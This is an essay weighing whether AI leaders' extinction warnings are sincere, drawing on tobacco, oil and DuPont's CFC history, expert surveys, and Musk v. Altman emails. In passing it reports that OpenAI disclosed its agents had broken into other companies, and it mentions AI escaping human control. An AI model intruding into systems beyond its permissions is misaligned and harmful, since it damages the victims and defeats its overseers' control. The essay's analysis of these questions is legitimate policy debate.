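### What internal papers can settle

Private papers such as Yeaman's memo could settle these disputes, but public statements could not, because honest and lying companies would have denied the danger in much the same words.

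Documents can also reveal what a harmless-looking agreement is for. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a strategic plan that a large British tobacco company commissioned in 1989. The plan shows that companies knew their voluntary codes on marketing did not work, and promoted them to head off laws and gain access to governments. The AI accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary, and its wording does not show whether the signatories see it as a step towards a law or a substitute for one.

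The evidence is much thinner for oil than for tobacco. Researchers can search millions of tobacco documents because courts and settlements forced the companies to release them. Supran and Oreskes had 32 internal documents from Exxon, mostly ones that journalists had found or the company had chosen to publish. When Shell's papers appeared, a spokesman would neither confirm nor deny that they were authentic, according to Scientific American's *Shell Grappled with Climate Change 20 Years Ago, Documents Show*. A company with embarrassing documents can also still win in court. In 2019 a New York judge cleared Exxon of misleading investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules, a narrower question than whether it had misled the public about the science.

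If an AI leader laughed at the idea of extinction in private messages, that would support the marketing explanation. Messages showing that he is more frightened than he admits would suggest that he is softening his warnings, as Jacob Coxon says many executives do. A company can also be frank about a future catastrophe but defensive about harm it may already have done, which is closer to the tobacco pattern. When the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI in 2025, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It may be right, but its warnings about extinction don't show how candid it is in a case like that.

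Philip Morris and Shell are also evidence against the hope that a company that admits a danger will then reduce it. Both described the harm accurately, but neither stopped expanding its business as a result. Glantz and colleagues credit Congress with only one clear victory over tobacco, the ban on smoking on aircraft, which the industry fought fiercely. The ban began with short flights in 1988 and covered all flights to and from the United States by 2000.

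## CFC producers: from resistance to a voluntary phase-out

DuPont, unlike the tobacco and oil companies, eventually stopped making its harmful product. It was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if research showed that they were dangerous, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop. DuPont's reasons are relevant to AI because many people would like an AI company to do something similar.

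Researchers at General Motors developed CFCs in the 1920s as refrigerants that were neither flammable nor poisonous. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays and foam, and to clean electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont, which sold them as Freon, owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). But DuPont had many other products, and in 1987 CFCs brought in roughly $600 million, about 2 percent of its revenue.

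### The promise of 1975

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* on what happens to CFCs after they escape. The gases are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland argued that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

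Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, and a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer and crop damage.

DuPont helped pay for academic research on the theory and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. Its officials promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". A spokesman also warned that industries relying on CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans.

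In 1975 Johnson Wax, a DuPont customer, said it would drop CFCs from its sprays. Other large customers followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but most European governments did not. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market. They had more factories than they needed, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont learned from this how costly a rule could be if it did not also bind foreign competitors.

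In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on their other uses. DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist the limits. The journalist Eugene Linden calls the alliance a masterstroke of lobbying because it included small businesses that used CFCs, and every member of Congress had some in his district. Senator John Chafee remembered "a parade of CFC users" telling him what he was about to do to their refrigeration business.

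DuPont supported some other regulations in the same period. It worked with Congress on a law requiring companies to test new chemicals, and it broke with its trade association to support a law that made polluters pay for cleaning up abandoned waste sites. Its support for those laws was a poor guide to how it would behave over CFCs.

### From a freeze to a phase-out

British scientists reported in 1985 that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica each spring. Existing models had predicted a slow decline in ozone, so nobody could explain the hole. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began a review of the evidence. They found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should not rise further.

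That September, DuPont announced its support for an international agreement to limit emissions. It still denied that there was an immediate hazard, and argued that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It added that substitutes could be on sale in about five years if the market or regulators provided the incentive.

The company had something like a freeze in mind, but EPA officials were saying that stopping chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere would take an immediate cut of 85 percent. Formal negotiations began in December 1986, according to a White House memo by Bledsoe (1987), *Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations*, and the American delegation pushed for eliminating CFCs. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the treaty, recalls in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that the American producers "screamed bloody murder". They felt the government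 was punishing them for having accepted mild limits. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. In his letter, which Greenpeace reproduces, he wrote that DuPont stood by its 1975 promise, but that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a scientific group led by NASA, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

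Multinational Monitor (1990) called DuPont's phase-out pledge mostly a public relations ploy because it set no timetable and applied only once substitutes were available. Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported that the company had since brought the end of CFC production forward to 1996 after further bad news about the ozone layer.

### Why DuPont changed its position

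DuPont said it had simply followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) also gives scientists much of the credit, arguing that a network of atmospheric researchers and concerned officials changed the policies of both DuPont and the US government. If science was the main cause, DuPont's position should have changed when the evidence did.

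| Date | Evidence about ozone | DuPont's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | National Academy of Sciences predicts an eventual loss of 16% | Fights new limits |
| 1982–83 | The Academy lowers its estimate to 2–4% | Opposes limits, and has already stopped research on substitutes |
| 1985–86 | Unexplained hole over Antarctica; DuPont's review predicts losses if production grows | Supports worldwide limits |
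| Late 1987 | Measurements from aircraft strongly link the hole to chlorine | Opposes deep cuts |
| March 1988 | Scientists report losses over the Northern Hemisphere | Announces a phase-out |

The last row fits very well. DuPont's refusal on 4 March and its promise on 24 March are hard to explain without the report that came between them. Parson thinks DuPont panicked. Maxwell and Briscoe think it had effectively decided in 1986 to leave the business, and that the report only sped up its exit. Heckert's letter fits Parson's account better, although a chairman might defend a product in public while planning to replace it. When Heckert signed the letter, DuPont's McFarland, the only industry scientist on the panel, probably knew roughly what it would report, but he may have had to keep that confidential.

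The earlier rows fit less well. DuPont fought regulation hardest when the official estimate was at its highest. It had stopped looking for substitutes by about 1981, when the threat of regulation was fading but the Academy had not yet lowered its estimate. Better evidence about the Antarctic hole in the months after the treaty did not change its position either.

Fear of liability would also explain why DuPont acted so soon after the panel reported. DuPont had publicly promised to stop if there was proof of harm, and it would have looked terrible in court if it had received that proof and carried on. But tracing one person's skin cancer to one company's gas would have been extremely difficult. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, also don't mention liability as a motive, so it remains a reasonable guess with little evidence behind it.

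There is much more evidence for profit as a motive. By the mid-1980s the two most widely used CFCs earned DuPont little, and large customers demanded discounts. The likely substitutes were hard to make, so few companies could compete, and Maxwell and Briscoe say DuPont expected to sell them for five to ten times the price of CFCs. It planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with one family of these chemicals. At five times the price, 40 percent of the volume brings in twice the revenue, though production costs would be higher too. A refrigerator contains so little refrigerant that its buyer would hardly notice the increase. But nobody would pay the higher price while CFCs were still for sale, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, DuPont manager Michael Parr later described the industry as one where "you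 make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

In a stronger version of this story, DuPont had secretly perfected a substitute and used the treaty to beat its European rivals. Parson traces this version to a 1993 paper that drew on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. Maxwell seems to have co-written that paper, but his 1997 article with Briscoe credits DuPont with only limited progress.

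Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether companies had been hiding finished substitutes by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible ones. There were few before 1987, and the number was not growing. Patents then rose by about 400 percent and articles by 500 percent, compared with other industrial chemicals that the treaty did not affect. A second method of comparison gave 135 and 180 percent. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed, but the increase was gradual and became statistically clear only in 1989. This makes it very unlikely that substitutes were ready before the treaty, although the counts cover the whole industry and so can't rule out one useful secret at DuPont.

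Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* disputes that the treaty came first, arguing that progress on alternatives had started long before and made it easier for governments to act. The two views are closer than they seem. Chemists had known since the 1970s which molecules might work, but that did not give producers a cheap, tested product that would run in existing refrigerators. DuPont could therefore see a promising market in 1986 without having anything ready to sell.

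DuPont's wish for common rules best explains why it asked for a treaty. In 1986 its managers remembered the aerosol ban and expected strict American limits unless the industry acted. Their support for the protocol depended on assurances that it would not favor European producers. DuPont mainly wanted to avoid paying alone, which is a milder motive than raising rivals' costs, although small producers in poorer countries did lose out to the large chemical companies.

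No single motive explains all five rows of the table. The danger of being regulated alone seems to explain most of DuPont's behaviour up to 1987, and the prospect of selling substitutes made a treaty easier to accept. But if DuPont had wanted only the profits from substitutes, it would have had little reason to protest so loudly against a 50 percent cut that would help create the market for them. The Ozone Trends Panel's report explains the timing of the final step.

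### How the treaty solved the coordination problem

Before 1987, any country that restricted CFCs risked losing business to countries that did not, like the companies in the earlier two-company game. The Montreal Protocol changed this by restricting trade with countries that did not join. Those countries could not sell CFCs to members, and members threatened to stop buying their goods made with CFCs.

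A hypothetical example shows why this worked. Suppose a country would have to spend $100 million to convert its factories, and its manufacturers earn $200 million from exporting refrigerators. If treaty members buy a fifth of those exports, staying out costs the country $40 million in lost sales, so it stays out. If members buy four fifths, staying out costs $160 million, and joining is cheaper. Each country that joins therefore gives the next one more reason to join. The protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the first members did not have to act alone.

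Trade restrictions also weakened the replacement argument. In August 1988, a businessman who relied on CFCs told The Christian Science Monitor that he suspected other companies would fill the gap if DuPont stopped making them (*Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*). Under the treaty, a company that tried this from a non-member country would be shut out of most of the world's markets.

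Governments could check compliance with simple arithmetic:

consumption = production + imports − exports − amounts destroyed

A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and their trade association already collected production figures.

The treaty also required industrialised countries to freeze CFC consumption at its 1986 level from 1989, cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by 50 percent from 1998. Companies that used CFCs could see that the chemicals were on the way out, and some acted early. In April 1988 the makers of foam food packaging agreed to switch to a substitute that did 95 percent less damage to ozone (Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*). Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them altogether, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Falkner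 (2005) emphasises that after 1987 companies like these, as well as the chemical producers, helped make a partial treaty effective.

In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. According to Dugoua, the first, modest cuts forced companies to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of further cuts and made them easier to negotiate. Parson gives much of the credit to a panel of technical experts, most of them from companies that used CFCs. Negotiators distrusted the producers and at first kept them off the panel. Parson's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that two studies in 1979 had concluded that the United States could cut its use by at most 25 or 50 percent at any price. The panel repeatedly found that faster cuts were possible, and was usually right. Its members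 worked for competing firms and had a protection from antitrust law that AI companies wanting to coordinate lack.

Poorer countries objected that they had not caused the problem, since industrialised countries consumed more than 80 percent of CFCs. The original treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 richer countries also set up a fund to help them pay for the phase-out, and promised to make the new technology easier to obtain. But the richer countries refused to make licensing compulsory, which protected DuPont and the other large producers.

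### Profit from a rule and promises to stop

DuPont expected to gain from the Montreal Protocol, and the protocol was still an excellent treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances of this kind coalitions of "the green and the greedy", and recommend that regulators look for more of them. If Anthropic would gain from the licensing law that Amodei proposes, that is a good reason to read the law carefully, but it does not make the law bad. Public approval of the protocol was also no reason to let DuPont profit from it however it liked. Congress taxed the company's windfall from rising CFC prices and limited some of the substitutes it hoped to sell, because those substitutes also damaged the ozone layer.

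DuPont's 1975 promise is less encouraging because it left the company to decide what counted as proof, and for 13 years the company decided that there wasn't enough. When DuPont acted, a treaty already bound its competitors and the company expected to have substitutes to sell. We can't know whether it would have kept its promise without the treaty and the prospect of substitutes, but it had not come close to doing so in 1980, when it had neither. DuPont's estimate of how long substitutes would take also depended on the rules it expected. In 1979, according to Parson, it said they would take ten years of research. In 1986, after doing almost no research in between, it said five years would be enough with the right incentives.

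For AI companies those conditions are much harder to meet. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success partly to clear scientific consensus and identifiable alternatives, and observes that AI moves faster and involves more kinds of participants. Governments did not wait for consensus on what caused the Antarctic hole, however, which came the year after the treaty (Parson, *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, 2003). A refrigerator runs just as cold on a gas that spares the ozone layer. Frontier AI has no equivalent substitute, because the ability that customers pay for is also what could make a model dangerous. A narrower or weaker model may be safer, but it won't do the same work.

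AI companies also have more money at stake than CFC producers did. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the whole CFC market at $2.7 billion a year, whereas Anthropic alone has agreed to buy $517 billion of computing capacity. DuPont could have lost its entire CFC business and remained one of the world's largest chemical companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell almost nothing besides AI. Google and Meta are closer to DuPont's position because they earn most of their money from advertising. They could better afford to stop, yet Meta's chief executive opposes even a coordinated slowdown.

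Scientists could also measure ozone, and a 3 percent loss meant the same thing to DuPont and its critics. Nobody can similarly measure the chance that AI escapes human control, and experts' guesses vary widely. An AI company that promises to stop if shown proof of danger should therefore say in advance which test results would count as proof, and let someone outside the company judge the results.

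## Whether the warnings follow the speaker's interests

Historians could compare DuPont's statements about ozone over many years and see which of its interests had changed between statements. AI leaders have left a public record of similar length, so we can compare what a leader said before he had an AI company with what he says now. We can also compare the leaders with people who have different things to gain.

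Two writers think these comparisons refute the most cynical explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) calls the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". It argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". The journalist Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Obsolete, December 2024) argues that if talk of extinction served the technology industry, more of its richest chief executives should be joining in. Both make a good case against an industry-wide conspiracy, but a weaker one against the suspicion that a particular leader has mixed motives.

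### Before the companies

| Leader | Early statement or act | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | Wrote in his 2008 doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster | Student; DeepMind began in 2010 |
| Dario Amodei | Debated how to make very powerful AI safe, October 2013 | Postdoctoral researcher in biophysics |
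| Demis Hassabis | Sought an ethics board when Google bought DeepMind, 2014 | Already ran DeepMind |
| Elon Musk | Called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", August 2014 | Ran Tesla and SpaceX; had invested in DeepMind |
| Sam Altman | Called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, February 2015 | Ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups; OpenAI began that December |

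Legg's record is the clearest, because he first warned about AI as a student, when he had nothing to sell. In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old and had no product, he told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Hassabis is the hardest to test, since his best-known early warnings date from after he had a company. Altman called for government regulation in a pair of blog posts in 2015, before OpenAI existed, but he was emailing Musk about an AI project by May of that year, so he may already have had the project in mind when he wrote them. Musk was warning about a technology that others were building, which is easier than warning about one's own.

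Alexander relies most on Amodei, and the 2013 conversation is more complicated than he suggests. Amodei and two others met staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-profit, to question its strategy. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that makes people happy by making them smile. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers everything in smiling faces, and nobody is happy. Amodei objected that such an AI would have "a very brittle model of the world". Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fully understand the difference between smiles and happiness, but its programmers would have misunderstood what it was doing.

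Amodei then suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world might first fail for a more ordinary reason, so an AI that worked properly would also tend to be safe. According to MIRI's (2014) summary, he found the smiling-faces kind of failure implausible. He also thought that examining the internal state of a question-answering AI should not be too hard, and that getting people to rally behind safety was relatively easy.

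So Alexander is wrong, at least about Amodei, to say that the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. Amodei argued then that Yudkowsky's fears were exaggerated. But he cared enough about the problem to debate it at length while he worked in biophysics, and it is hard to believe that he later invented his concern to sell Claude.

By July 2017 Amodei was leading a small safety team at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit with no shares to promote. Alexander quotes an interview that month with the podcast *80,000 Hours*, in which Amodei worried about getting organisations to cooperate on safety as more of them saw how powerful AI was. An adviser he hired that year proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Amodei's 2026 plan for pacing resembles this proposal, although in 2017 he had no company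 whose lead such a plan could protect. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) reports his view that the research most valuable for AI safety would also help to solve current problems.

These records show where the leaders' beliefs came from, but not why they voice them now. Someone could have feared AI in 2015, stopped fearing it by 2023, and kept warning about it because the warnings had become useful. More plausibly, he could have feared it throughout but spoken up only when it suited him.

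The 2013 transcript also fits the idea that AI companies select for people who are worried about AI but confident that the problem can be managed, though one conversation can't establish a pattern. Amodei was already concerned, years before he had any shares in Anthropic, but he thought the problem more manageable than Yudkowsky did. He went on to found a company to build superhuman AI, while Yudkowsky became a campaigner against building it.

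### Altman's changes of tone

Altman has said alarming and reassuring things at different stages of OpenAI's growth.

| Date | What Altman said or did | OpenAI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime | In planning |
| January 2023 | Described the bad case as "lights out for all of us" | Had released ChatGPT two months earlier |
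| May 2023 | Signed the extinction statement and asked the Senate for licensing | Leading the market |
| November 2023 | Said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct" | About to go through his brief dismissal by the board |
| September 2024 | Published an essay on AI's future that did not mention extinction | About to raise $6.6 billion |
| May 2025 | Told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" | Valued at $300 billion |
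| September 2026 | Endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown | Had disclosed in July that its agents had broken into other companies |

Obsolete had covered this record up to Altman's September 2024 essay, in which the only drawback he specified was upheaval in the labour market. Lovely thinks Altman was playing down the risk of extinction as OpenAI came closer to profitability. He noticed a similar change in Amodei, who published a long essay on the benefits of AI in October 2024, partly to shed his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely thinks founders who had long expected both enormous benefits and enormous dangers came under pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as their companies grew, and that fear of regulation probably mattered most. He allows that they may also have changed their minds as they watched AI develop.

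This doesn't fit the marketing explanation well. If Altman thought that fear of extinction impressed investors, he had little reason to stop mentioning it in the essay, about a week before OpenAI announced its $6.6 billion in funding. His interests may well have influenced what he said, but by 2024 they seem to have favoured reassurance. Growth alone doesn't explain the change, since OpenAI was already growing very quickly in early 2023, when he was still speaking frankly about disaster.

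Altman also seems to adapt to his audience. He called for AI licences when senators of both parties were worried about ChatGPT, and opposed compulsory approval two years later, when the Trump administration wanted fewer rules. He could have changed his position sincerely, for example because he came to think that current models were less dangerous or that licensing would work badly. But because his message has changed this much, any single statement is weak evidence of what he believes.

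Several things could explain why Altman sounded alarmed again in September 2026. OpenAI's own agents had attacked other companies, and many of its staff wanted preparations for a slowdown. Amodei had spoken first, which made it less risky for Altman to agree. A slowdown might also have helped OpenAI catch up with Anthropic. All of these fit, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered to him.

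### Researchers outside the companies

Alexander's main evidence about independent experts is a survey of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, which Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has run four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round. Alexander says most respondents were academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 percent thought AI safety research deserved higher priority.

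The 2023 round was larger. AI Impacts wrote to 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent (AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023)). It assigned each person at random to one of three versions of the extinction question:

- How likely is it that future advances in AI will cause extinction or similar disempowerment? The median answer was 5 percent.
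- How likely is this within the next 100 years? The median was again 5 percent.
- How likely is it that humans' inability to control advanced AI will cause this? The median was 10 percent.

The average for the first version was 16.2 percent, about three times the median, because some researchers gave very high answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that, depending on the wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10 percent chance. But 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

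Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey after it had produced headlines about a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. One concern is that worried people were more likely to reply. The possible effect is easy to calculate. If a share s of respondents are worried, and worried people were k times as likely to respond as everyone else, then:

worried share of all researchers = s ÷ (s + k × (1 − s))

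If half of a survey's respondents are worried, but worried researchers were twice as likely as others to respond, the true share of worried researchers is 33 percent. If they were three times as likely, it is 25 percent. Even a large response bias would therefore leave a substantial minority of researchers worried.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that the bias was so large. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only 10.3 percent said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or not at all about the subject, the median answer was still 5 percent.

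*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an almost identical question to people attending an openly advertised discussion of the subject at Harvard. Their average answer before the event was much higher, at 50.5 percent. Two years of progress in AI may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend such an event are presumably much more worried than most researchers.

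The low level of prior thought is also a weakness, because an estimate from someone who has barely considered the question isn't worth much as a forecast. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety.

These figures only partly support Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. In 2023, AI Impacts found medians of at least 5 percent among both academic and industry researchers, which supports him. But Amodei's 25 percent is far higher, though it may cover more than extinction. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading experts from August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks,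 but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at frontier AI companies. The insiders may know more about the newest models, or their jobs may have encouraged them to expect dramatic progress.

Opinion outside the companies may since have moved closer to the leaders' position. In a new survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

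Surveys like these can show that a worry is common among informed people, which makes it less surprising that a chief executive shares it. If roughly half of researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, it is reasonable to start by assuming even odds that a leader we know nothing else about does too. The surveys can't show whether Altman or Amodei is in the worried half, or why he talks about the risk on a given day.

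### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio began warning the public about extinction in 2023. LeCun remains unworried. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate of the risk as below 0.01 percent and Bengio's as 20 percent.

Alexander observes that Hinton and Bengio, the two who are worried, don't run AI companies, while LeCun runs one worth $3 billion. He describes neither Hinton nor Bengio as affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had spent a decade at Google and left in May 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. If warnings of extinction were good for Google, he would not have needed to leave to give them. Some researchers who resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic have likewise become more outspoken. Paul Christiano, who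 left OpenAI in 2021, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Bengio has some interest in the danger being taken seriously, since in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and depends on donors who think the danger is real. LeCun has an interest in the opposite conclusion. He thinks today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and his company is developing an alternative. But he was dismissing fears of an AI takeover long before he founded it, so he didn't invent his confidence to help his company, just as Altman didn't invent his worries to help OpenAI. LeCun worked for Facebook for most of that time, which might have influenced him, or he might simply think the others are wrong.

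Three people are too few to show how company ownership affects opinion. Their split does show that distinguished experts can look at much the same technology and disagree by a factor of more than a thousand, so a leader could end up on either side without a hidden motive.

### Chief executives who play the danger down

When Lovely examined the largest technology companies in 2024, Musk was the only current chief executive among them who had explicitly said that AI posed an existential risk. The others mostly promised large benefits and manageable problems:

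- Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. In 2024 he said that nothing the field would work on in the next year came close to posing such risks.
- Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, described the fear of an AI overlord as "overhyped" in 2018. His successor, Andy Jassy, praised AI in a 2024 letter to shareholders without mentioning extinction.
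- Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it.

Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, so both investors stood to gain if frightening stories made those businesses more valuable. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon told reassuring stories instead, which is good evidence against an industry-wide plot.

The calm of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia is weaker evidence about the motives of companies that mainly sell models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Nvidia sells the chips that provide it. A limit on training would reduce their sales, while a rule that favoured OpenAI over a start-up would do little for Nvidia, which supplies both. Their calm can therefore be suspected of self-interest, just as Amodei's alarm can. A seller of models might gain from seeming powerful or careful even if a seller of chips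 would not.

Zuckerberg is a better comparison, because Meta trains its own models. Obsolete, citing Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, recounts that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a 2014 meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI, so he evidently thought the warnings were bad for business. But Meta later released many of its models openly, so strict safety rules could have hurt it more than rivals that kept theirs closed.

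Differences within one company are more revealing, because colleagues have similar commercial interests. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 extinction statement while Nadella was playing down the danger. At Google, Hassabis signed it but Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, did not, even though he had acknowledged in an interview that humanity might lose control of the technology. Personal conviction presumably explains some of these differences, but a chief executive also has to consider how his words affect the share price.

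### Ng's incentives to frighten

Andrew Ng's account is harder to refute than a claim of a plot, because it doesn't require anyone to coordinate. Besides regulation that hurts competitors, his 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch lists several rewards for frightening people. Some, such as investment, publicity and a reputation for caution, are part of the marketing explanation. Others go to people outside the AI companies. Politicians can pose as the public's protectors, and consultants can sell help complying with AI laws.

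Ng thinks people may also drift into alarmism. Someone makes a mild statement about danger, gets attention or praise, makes a stronger one, and then feels obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. This could happen to an academic as easily as to a chief executive, so pointing to Hinton and Bengio doesn't disprove it.

Altman's record fits Ng's account poorly, because he began with an extreme warning and became milder as his audience grew. Amodei's fits somewhat better. He was sceptical of the most frightening scenarios in 2013 and far more alarmed by 2026, and he received a great deal of attention in between. But AI also became far more capable during that time, and he wrote an optimistic essay partway through it. To distinguish Ng's account from an ordinary change of mind, a researcher would need to check whether a person's warnings became stronger after praise even when nothing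 new had happened in AI.

People who dismiss the warnings can also benefit from doing so. A famous researcher who calls the danger nonsense gets plenty of attention, and an investor in AI start-ups, such as Ng, has reason to oppose rules that might burden them. Ng openly supports open-source AI.

The survey by Grace and colleagues is useful here because its respondents had almost nothing to gain. AI Impacts paid many of them about $50 whatever they answered, and no newspaper would quote an individual reply. At least 38 percent still put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. A desire for attention, investment or favourable laws can't easily explain those answers, although the researchers may have absorbed their fears from people who did have such incentives.

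## What leaders say in private and under legal liability

A leader who doesn't believe his own warnings has little reason to repeat them in private, unless he wants something from the person he is writing to. He also has to be careful in a prospectus, because investors can sue over false statements. Private messages and legal filings are therefore better evidence of what leaders believe than essays and speeches are. But they can't show whether a sincere belief is also self-serving, because a leader would express it in private either way.

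The evidence covers the companies unevenly. Most of the private messages come from OpenAI's founders, because Musk sued them. The fullest statement to investors comes from Anthropic, because it had to publish a prospectus before it could sell shares to the public. The evidence about Hassabis mainly shows that his rivals feared him.

### The OpenAI founders' emails

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in early 2024, alleging that the company had strayed from its mission of building responsible AI and had become beholden to Microsoft, its largest investor. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI responded by publishing some of his old emails and accusing him of suing because it was succeeding without him. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* catalogues the additional emails, photographs and corporate documents that came out during the trial. These exhibits are better evidence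 than the result of whether the founders feared AI, because the dispute was about OpenAI's duties to Musk and to its charitable mission.

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, run through some kind of non-profit, which would aggressively support regulation. The email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that both sides released.

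Here Altman makes the replacement argument in private, about seven months before OpenAI existed, so he didn't invent it later to excuse ChatGPT. But he wanted help from Musk, who was rich and had publicly called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Musk's lawyers later claimed that Altman had preyed on Musk's fears to win his support. Altman had expressed much the same fear on his public blog that February, which makes it less likely that he made it up for Musk, although Musk could have read the blog too.

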